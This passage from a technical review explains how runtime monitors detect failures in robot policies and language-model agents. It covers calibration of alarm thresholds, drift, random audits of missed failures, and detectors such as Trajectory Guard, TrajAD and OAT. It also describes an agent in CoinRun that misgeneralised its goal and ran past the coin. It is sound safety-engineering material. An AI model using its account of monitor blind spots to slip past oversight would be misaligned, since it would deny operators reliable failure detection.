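Returning the arm to an earlier position doesn't restore the objects it was handling. If a cup has slipped out of the gripper, the arm may return to a position where it should be holding the cup. Rewind-IL can handle some of these cases because it chooses the checkpoint based on what the policy currently observes, so it can return to an earlier stage that resembles the current scene. It can't recover a cup that has broken or rolled out of reach. Zheng and colleagues list checking the scene before a return as future work. Their direct return also assumes a clear path. For cluttered workspaces, they suggest retracing the recorded movements or using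 a motion planner.

A false alarm does relatively little harm here, since the robot only repeats part of the task. The threshold can therefore be lower than in a monitor that calls a person for every alarm. However, Rewind-IL doesn't limit the number of returns, so a policy that always fails at the same step could keep returning and failing forever. An engineer should add a limit and have the system call a person when the robot reaches it.

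### Switching to a backup controller

A backup controller can keep the robot working when it can't safely stop or go back. The drone in Feldman and colleagues' simulation plans its path 20 steps ahead, and the monitor checks whether any part of that path enters the danger zone around past errors. The monitor can therefore raise an alarm up to 20 steps before the drone would enter the zone.

After an alarm, the backup controller finds the nearest recorded safe flight and steers the drone towards it while avoiding the danger zone. It hands control back once the drone is close to that flight and the predicted time of entry into the zone has passed, or after a time limit.

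A backup that steered the drone towards flights that had actually been safe cut crashes in simulation from 52 to 14 percent. Feldman and colleagues also tried a backup that chose the actions with the lowest risk according to a learned network. The drone still crashed in 50 percent of rollouts, although the predicted risk stayed low. They suspect that this backup chose actions unlike any in the training data, for which the network's predictions were wrong. The first backup doesn't rely on such predictions.

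They then made 30 flights with a physical drone, five for each of six combinations of start and goal. The drone avoided mistakes the original planner had made in simulation. It passed higher above a table, didn't get stuck near a gate, and didn't fly through a ladder. But they compared these flights only with simulated ones and gave no failure rate for them, so the only measured improvement is the drop in simulation.

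Even if all 30 flights were safe, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate would be 9.5 percent, above the 5 percent target. The risk score also occasionally crossed its threshold in the physical flights, which it didn't do in simulation with the backup. Feldman and colleagues suggest this is due to differences between the simulated and real drones. A motion-capture system in the room supplied the drone's position, so the results provide little evidence about a drone that has to estimate its position from a camera.

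### How calibration goes stale

A threshold becomes less reliable as current rollouts diverge from those used for calibration. Römer and colleagues, for example, prove their limit on false alarms only for successful rollouts under familiar conditions. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) warns that worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in operator behavior can also make a threshold unreliable during a long deployment.

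In Xu and colleagues' simulations, FAIL-Detect's thresholds calibrated under ordinary conditions still worked after the camera bump. On the physical robots, they sometimes flagged most rollouts in a changed scene, so Xu and colleagues recalibrated them using successful rollouts from each new scene.

Collecting successes for recalibration can be slow, because the policy often performs worse in a changed scene. If it succeeds in 52 percent of rollouts, as the diffusion policy did with the green towel, collecting 19 successes takes about 37 rollouts. Recalibration can also hide a problem. Slow, jerky successes have higher scores, so they raise the threshold, and the monitor may then miss failures that begin with slow, jerky movement. Before recalibrating, the engineer should decide whether those successes are good enough or the policy needs work first.

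The miss rate depends on whether the failures themselves have changed. Let d be the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of error states, which is the largest change in the probability of any set of states. If the monitor had an average miss rate of at most ε before the change, its new average is at most

ε + d.

With ε = 5 percent and d = 10 percent, the limit is 15 percent. Feldman and colleagues give a looser limit, ε + (2d − d²)N/(N + 1), which is 23 percent for N = 25 recorded errors. Their theorem gives a minimum for the share of errors the monitor catches, although the inequality is printed as a maximum.

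A robot can therefore start from new positions without needing a new danger zone, as long as it still fails in the same states. If only the mix of known failures changes, d is at most half the sum of the absolute changes in their shares. For example, if the split between two failures changes from 50/50 to 80/20, d is at most 30 percent. This limit is cautious, since the miss rate in the earlier drone test stayed nearly the same when only the mix changed.

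### Preparing for changes in advance

SAFECAST, by Rajaprakash and colleagues, tries to cover likely changes before deployment by adding rollouts with distracting objects or reworded instructions to the probe's training data, the calibration set, or both. The physical tests included new objects, new tasks, clutter, and different lighting and starting positions.

The table shows F1, the harmonic mean of precision and the share of failures detected, on a physical robot. Higher is better.

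| Method | F1, π0 | F1, π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| Changed scenes in training only | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Changed scenes in calibration only | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Changed scenes in both | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Alarm in every rollout | 0.73 | 0.77 |

Training on changed scenes helped with both policies, but for π0 none of the monitors matched the F1 score of raising an alarm every time. Constant alarms score well on F1 when failures are common, and about 58 percent of the π0 rollouts failed. The figures are also averages over nine false-alarm targets, from 10 to 90 percent, most of which would be useless in practice. They therefore don't show how well SAFECAST would work at a single sensible threshold.

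Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't restore the conformal guarantee and may fail under changes they didn't include. Even when the mix of scenes in deployment matches the calibration set, the guarantee covers only the average over that mix. If half the rollouts are in familiar scenes, an average false-alarm rate of 5 percent could mean 1 percent in those scenes and 9 percent in changed ones. An engineer who needs to limit the false-alarm rate in each kind of scene has to calibrate separately for each.

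### What to recalibrate, and when

| Change | What to do |
|---|---|
| New lighting, camera position or background | Test the old threshold on new successes, and reset it if false alarms have risen |
| New object or task | Reset the threshold and test the monitor on failures from the new task |
| Retrained policy | Recompute the embeddings, refit the score, reset the threshold and collect new failures |
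| New chunk length or number of samples | Recalculate any action-based score and reset its threshold |
| New response, such as returning to a checkpoint | Calibrate on rollouts that include the response |
| No known change | Check a sample of recent rollouts on a fixed schedule |

A retrained policy requires the most work because it may embed the same observation differently and fail in different ways. Certified limits can also fail on unseen tasks, as they did for VLA-TuG, so an engineer can't assume that a guarantee will hold on a new task.

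Responding to alarms also changes the rollouts. If the response returns the policy to an earlier checkpoint, a time-varying threshold will no longer match the stage of the task. The threshold should restart from the time at which rollouts usually reach that checkpoint, or the engineer should use a constant threshold.

Gradual changes are harder to notice. Suppose an engineer calibrates with 19 successes and a 5 percent false-alarm target, then finds that 12 of the next 100 successes would have triggered alarms. Because the threshold came from such a small sample, 12 or more false alarms would occur about 11 percent of the time even if nothing had changed. The probability would be only 0.4 percent if the true false-alarm rate were exactly 5 percent. A larger calibration set makes real changes easier to recognise. Feldman and colleagues suggest ranking each new result against the earlier ones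 and running a sequential test on the ranks, which lets the engineer check after every rollout.

Another option is to adjust the monitor continuously. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) describes a monitor for VLAs that updates its failure score from the outcome of each rollout. It sets its threshold by adaptive conformal inference, a method that tightens or loosens the threshold in response to recent errors. When applied to false alarms, the basic rule is

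αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − eₜ),

where α is the long-run target, αₜ is the target used to set the current threshold, and γ is the step size. The error eₜ is 1 if a successful rollout triggered an alarm and 0 if it didn't. With α = 5 percent and γ = 0.02, each false alarm lowers αₜ by 1.9 percentage points and raises the threshold. Each success without an alarm raises αₜ by 0.1 points. The two effects balance when 1 success in 20 triggers an alarm.

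This keeps the average rate near the target over a long period, but the rate on a particular day could be much higher. The rule also requires the true outcome of every rollout. If the robot stops at an alarm, nobody knows whether the rollout would have failed, so eₜ is unknown.

### Auditing rollouts without an alarm

Operators usually review only the flagged rollouts, so they rarely find the failures that the monitor missed. They can estimate how many there were by auditing a random sample of the rest.

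Suppose reviewers conclude that 30 flagged rollouts were true failures. Another 1,000 rollouts had no alarm, and the reviewers watch a random 100 of these and find 2 failures. Each reviewed rollout represents ten, so the monitor missed about 20 failures. The estimated missed-risk rate is

20 / (20 + 30) = 40 percent.

Without the audit, the engineer might have believed that the monitor caught every failure. But two missed failures are too few for a precise estimate. The exact 95 percent confidence interval for 2 in 100 is 0.24 to 7.0 percent, or between 2 and 70 missed failures in 1,000 rollouts. If the 30 detected failures are real, the monitor could have missed from 7 to 70 percent of all failures.

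The table shows what more reviewing would achieve. In the last row, the reviewers watch the 100 unflagged rollouts with the highest scores and 100 chosen at random from the other 900.

| Unflagged rollouts reviewed | Failures found | Estimated misses | Missed-risk rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 100 | 2 | 20 | 40% | 7 to 70% |
| Random 200 | 4 | 20 | 40% | 15 to 63% |
| Random 500 | 10 | 20 | 40% | 24 to 55% |
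| Highest 100, then a random 100 | 9 + 1 | 9 + 9 = 18 | 38% | 24 to 66% |

The intervals are calculated as if the reviewed rollouts were a small part of a much larger set. With 500 rollouts reviewed, the reviewers have watched half of all the unflagged ones, so an interval that accounted for this would be noticeably narrower.

Reviewing the highest-scoring rollouts first finds more failures for the same effort, and those failures are useful for improving the monitor, but it doesn't lower the upper limit. A policy that confidently picks up the wrong object can have a low score, and only the random sample from the other 900 rollouts can show how common such failures are.

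An automatic check of the outcome, such as a camera that confirms the square is on the peg, can cover every rollout, but it will also make mistakes. If it wrongly reports failure in 1 percent of 980 successes, it adds about 10 false misses to the 20 real ones. A person should therefore check the failures it reports and a random sample of its reported successes.

### Finding out what would have happened

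The figure of 30 true failures is also uncertain if the robot stopped at each alarm, because some of those rollouts might have succeeded had they continued. Suppose 50 rollouts were flagged in total. If the engineer counted all 50 as failures, the estimated missed-risk rate would fall from 40 percent to 29 percent (20/70).

Running the monitor silently avoids this problem. The monitor records when it would have raised an alarm, but the robot carries on, and the usual safeguards, such as force limits and a person with a stop button, remain in place. Zheng and colleagues similarly let their baseline policy run to the end even after the score crossed its threshold, so its 66.7 percent success rate includes any rollouts in which the policy recovered on its own. A silent period is most useful before deployment and after a policy update, though it has to be long if the policy rarely fails.

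Once the alarms are active, the engineer can let a random share of flagged rollouts continue. If 10 of the 50 flagged rollouts continue and 6 of those fail, the estimated number of true failures among the 50 is 30. The exact confidence interval for 6 in 10 is 26 to 88 percent, or 13 to 44 failures. Even if the number of missed failures were known to be 20, the missed-risk rate could be anywhere from 31 to 60 percent.

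When an alarm comes, the software has to choose at random which rollouts continue. An operator would be more likely to let the harmless-looking ones continue, which would make the monitor appear to raise more false alarms than it does. The engineer should exclude stages in which a failure could injure someone or cause serious damage, and estimate the error rates for those stages from simulation or staged tests. A person should watch the rollouts that continue and step in if necessary. The engineer can count an intervention as a failure, as long as the rule for stepping in is written down beforehand.

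These rollouts also prevent a gradual error in recalibration. If the robot stops at every alarm, every rollout that finishes successfully has scores below the threshold. Suppose the threshold initially flags 5 percent of the rollouts that would succeed if allowed to finish, and an engineer regularly resets it to flag 5 percent of the successful rollouts since the last reset. The threshold drops each time, and after five resets it would flag 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26 percent, of the rollouts that would succeed. To avoid this, the engineer can recalibrate on silent rollouts, or include the flagged rollouts that continued and succeeded. If one flagged rollout in five continues, each of those successes should count five times.

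## Applying the methods to software agents

A language-model agent is a policy whose actions are text. At each step, a large language model receives the task and the history so far, writes reasoning and calls a tool, such as a web search or a shell command. The software adds the tool's output to the history before the next step. An engineer can score these steps, set a threshold and count misses per rollout, as for a robot, but novelty is much harder to measure.

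A robot's observation has a fixed number of measurements, but a software agent's state is a document that grows with every step, and distance between documents has no natural unit. Commands that delete different files may differ by one letter and have very different consequences, and two searches with no words in common may return the same page. An embedding can place texts on similar topics close together even when they differ in risk.

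Normal behaviour also varies more. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) recorded agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web. On the BrowseComp benchmark, 87 percent of rollouts contained at least one explicit change of direction, and the average was 8.5. An abandoned line of search is therefore poor evidence of failure. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) allows for this by treating a rollout as failing only from the first critical error that the agent never corrects.

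### Trajectory Guard

Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, first tried standard novelty detectors on the average embedding of the steps in an agent's plan. Averaging hides isolated mistakes, because one wrong step in ten contributes only a tenth of the average.

Trajectory Guard instead uses a recurrent network, which processes the steps in order and compresses them to 128 numbers. Training minimises

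max[0, d(t, p) − d(t, p′) + 1] + 0.5 × reconstruction error,

where t represents a task, p its own plan, p′ the plan for another task, and d the distance between them. The first term pulls each plan towards its task, and the second makes the network reconstruct the steps. A plan can therefore get a high score because it doesn't suit the task or because its steps don't fit together. On validation data, F1 was 0.92 with both terms, 0.82 with the first alone and 0.75 with the second alone.

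The training data were 5,752 valid plans from two public collections, one of customer requests in fields such as banking and telecoms, the other of tool calls. For the test, GPT-5 inserted one to three wrong steps into valid plans. In one telecoms plan, for example, it added a step to search for new applications to download. The table covers 836 of these altered plans and 1,000 valid ones. Its false-alarm rates are calculated from the published precision and recall.

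| Detector | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Guard | 9% | 5% |
| Gemini Flash 1.5, prompted as a judge | 2% | 6% |
| GPT-4o Mini, prompted as a judge | 3% | 10% |
| Autoencoder on averaged embeddings | 43% | 8% |
| One-class SVM on averaged embeddings | 29% | 73% |
| Isolation forest on averaged embeddings | 30% | 78% |

The last two detectors did no better than raising alarms at random. This is good evidence against averaging a plan's embeddings, but Advani didn't test a distance score on each step separately. Trajectory Guard took 0.03 seconds per plan, while the two judges took 0.6 to 0.7 seconds. Speed matters less for a software agent than for a robot, because a software agent can usually wait between steps.

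The altered plans may be easier to detect than real failures. GPT-5 only added steps, so each altered plan should be longer than its original, and counting steps might detect some of them. The threshold also came from validation plans that GPT-5 had altered in the same way. Advani acknowledges a risk of circularity and adds two outside tests. Trajectory Guard missed 8 percent of 184 real failures in Who&When, a set of logs from systems in which several agents cooperate. It missed 14 percent of 3,802 cases in RAS-Eval, but that benchmark covers security rather than accidental failure.

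Neither outside set contains normal rollouts, so a monitor that always raised an alarm would have missed nothing. Trajectory Guard may have flagged many of the Who&When logs only because they differ from the single-agent plans it trained on. It also did worse on long plans, with an F1 of 0.87 on plans of 11 or more steps, compared with 0.96 on plans of two to five.

### TrajAD

An agent that makes a mistake could return to the step before it and try again, much as Rewind-IL returns a robot arm to a checkpoint. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the 4-billion-parameter language model Qwen3-4B to find the mistake. The model reads a rollout's history, labels the rollout normal or anomalous, and gives the number of the first wrong step.

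The training examples start from expert rollouts in mathematics, reasoning, programming, web navigation and simulated household tasks. The software alters one step, and a language model then writes the rest of the rollout as if the agent had continued from the error. This is more realistic than inserting a stray step, because one mistake leads to others. The process produces 31,742 anomalous rollouts, each paired with its original. Ten percent of these are used as the test set.

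| Model | Missed | Precision | Right step and right error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrajAD | 18% | 83% | 54% |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained for the task | 31% | 79% | 6% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained for the task | 30% | 76% | 6% |
| Gemma-3-4B, untrained for the task | 35% | 69% | 9% |
| Phi-3-Mini, untrained for the task | 72% | 68% | 3% |

Half of the test rollouts are normal, so TrajAD's precision implies a false-alarm rate of about 17 percent. That figure is approximate, because the published F1 scores don't match the published precision and recall. Phi-3-Mini's precision and recall, for example, should give an F1 score of about 54 percent, but the paper reports 31. The comparison also leaves out large models, which may do much better without special training.

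About a third of the anomalies are rollouts in which the agent completed the task with wasted steps. Flagging these rollouts may save money, but would count as a false alarm under the definitions used for robots. The 18 percent is therefore not a missed-risk rate in the usual sense.

Liu and colleagues had people check 500 of the labels, and the checkers agreed with the marked step in 94.5 percent of cases. This shows that the labels are accurate, but not that agents make such errors on their own. When the researchers left the household tasks out of training, TrajAD's F1 on them fell by less than a point, to 83 percent, while the share of cases in which it identified both the right step and the right error fell from 53 to 38 percent. But the same procedure had created the errors in those tasks, so this tested TrajAD on new tasks, not on new kinds of failure.

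They propose returning to the step before the error but report no experiment in which an agent did so. Because the wrong step is identified in nearly half of cases, the agent would often return to the wrong place. Deleting the later part of the history is easy, and restoring a saved copy of the file system can undo changes to files, but neither can unsend an email.

### Failures that occur naturally

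Studies of natural failures give less encouraging results. In *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained their method, OAT, on successes alone, as in the robot studies. OAT learns how a language model's embeddings change from step to step in successful rollouts and scores each step by its distance from the predicted path. The team used 103 successful rollouts for training and calibration, then tested OAT on 88 rollouts that had failed without interference, in which the responsible steps had been labelled by hand.

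| Method | F1 for finding the responsible steps | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|
| OAT with a conformal threshold | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| Isolation forest on single steps | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| One-class SVM on single steps | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| One step chosen at random | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 0.18 | 0.52 |

The standard detectors looked useless on averaged plans but came close to the sequence model when they scored each step separately. None of the methods did well, and the test measures only how well they locate an error in a rollout already known to have failed. OAT also scales time by the rollout's final length, so it can't run live in this form. Twenty percent of normal steps exceed its threshold, so a live monitor should set its threshold from each rollout's highest score instead.

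Uncertainty scores have a different weakness. They may become informative only at the end. Li and colleagues asked five models to state their confidence at every step while answering three sets of research questions. Halfway through, the area under the ROC curve for stated confidence averaged 0.60, and no other uncertainty score did better. By the final step, the average had risen to 0.85. The table shows how this affects alarms, with false-alarm rates calculated from the average precision, recall and failure rate.

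| Time of check | Alarm if confidence is below | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway | 80% | 38% | 48% |
| Halfway | 90% | 4% | 88% |
| Final step | 80% | 54% | 4% |
| Final step | 90% | 24% | 17% |

Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to agents changing direction, since an agent's confidence in a search it later abandons is a poor predictor of its final answer. The area under the curve at the halfway point was higher, at 0.66 to 0.78, on command-line tasks, where agents change direction less often and early commands have lasting effects.

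A late warning is still useful for a research agent, because a wrong answer does no harm until someone relies on it. In one set of tests, restarting when the agent's final confidence was low produced more correct answers than pausing midway to reconsider, and took a similar number of steps. An agent that can delete files or make payments needs an earlier warning.

Access to a model's internal activity may make early warnings possible. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict failure from the embeddings of three small models as they played a crafting game and shopped in a simulated store. In the crafting game, the area under the ROC curve was 0.86 after one step for the best model. In the store, the area for another model rose from 0.59 at the first step to 0.90 at the third. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) found that simple features of the first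 tool call and its result also predicted later failure when some tool results were unreliable.

These findings don't necessarily contradict those of Li and colleagues, whose models were much larger and could make up to 80 tool calls per question. An engineer should measure how accuracy changes over a rollout before deciding when the monitor may intervene.

### Learning when to ask an expert

Some agents in simulated worlds hand control to an expert when they reach a state they may not be able to handle. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent must reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right. In the test it could be anywhere, and the agent tended to run past it to the right-hand wall.

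The researchers compared several rules for requesting help over 1,000 levels. Five of them used uncertainty about the next action, such as a low probability for the agent's preferred move. Under these rules, the agent mostly requested help at the wall, after it had passed the coin. A novelty detector called Deep SVDD, which measures how far an observation lies from the centre of the training data, did better when it used the agent's own embedding. But requesting help at random, at the same rate, worked about as well as the detector and better than all five uncertainty rules.

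To find out how much better a rule could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two rules directly on the changed levels, and both far outperformed random requests. The rule that used the full image requested help in 11.4 percent of steps with the coin in view and never without it. The rule that used the embedding requested help less often with the coin in view (6.1 percent) than without it (13.4 percent). It tended to request help near ledges, where the coin often was. The embedding apparently omitted the coin, since during training the agent could succeed by always going right.

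*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 19 environments, including grid mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. Each method's score was the task reward minus a penalty for every step the expert controlled. Simple uncertainty rules clearly beat Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments, though no method came first in more than three. Requesting the expert at random again did well against the other methods.

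This is weak evidence against novelty detection in general, because Danesh and colleagues tested one detector with its default settings. Their appendix also describes the detector's rule backwards, with the agent calling the expert when the anomaly score is low. If the code works this way too, the comparison is meaningless. The two studies' results may also differ because uncertainty rules work when an unfamiliar state makes the agent unsure which action to take, and the CoinRun agent ran confidently past the coin.

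Their method for choosing a threshold could be useful elsewhere, because it doesn't require access to the expert. They train a deliberately weak copy of the agent, use the original agent as the expert, and pick the threshold that works best for this pair on the training tasks. They need only the original agent's average score from the changed environment, which they use to decide how weak to make the copy. In most environments, choosing the threshold on the real test tasks would have improved results only slightly. They had to exclude environments in which they couldn't make a suitably weak copy.

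### What carries over from robots

| Part of the procedure | Status for software agents |
|---|---|
| Counting misses and false alarms per rollout | Carries over, with onset at the first error the agent doesn't correct |
| Threshold from the highest score in each successful rollout | Carries over if the agent, tools and mix of tasks stay the same |
| Confidence intervals, clustering by task and random audits | Carry over |
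| Threshold that varies with the step number | Doubtful, since step 10 may be a first search in one rollout and a final check in another |
| Novelty scores on embeddings | Little evidence on natural failures and successes together |
| Disagreement between sampled actions | Little evidence during a rollout, and differently worded commands may do the same thing |
| Returning to an earlier step | Proposed in TrajAD without a test of recovery |

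Successful rollouts are easier to collect from software agents than from robots. *AgentTether* (2026), for example, describes a detector trained on 21,143 of them, mostly from command-line and programming tasks. Ruan and colleagues use successful rollouts to guarantee a limit on false alarms. Their monitor checks an agent at each of its first six steps, and the limit applies to the share of successful rollouts stopped at any of the six. With a 10 percent limit, the monitor cut the text the agents generated by up to 60 percent.

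To certify with 95 percent confidence that the false-alarm rate is at most 1 percent, an engineer needs 299 successful rollouts without a false alarm, by the same arithmetic as for missed failures. This assumes the rollouts are independent, but Ruan and colleagues ran each crafting task eight times, and results from the same task may be correlated. If that correlation were 0.3 and all eight attempts at each task succeeded, the engineer would need about 930 successes to get the same information.

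The monitors were recalibrated for each model and environment, and weren't tested on new ones without recalibration. An engineer should therefore recalibrate the monitor after changing the model version, prompt or tools, as they would after retraining a policy.
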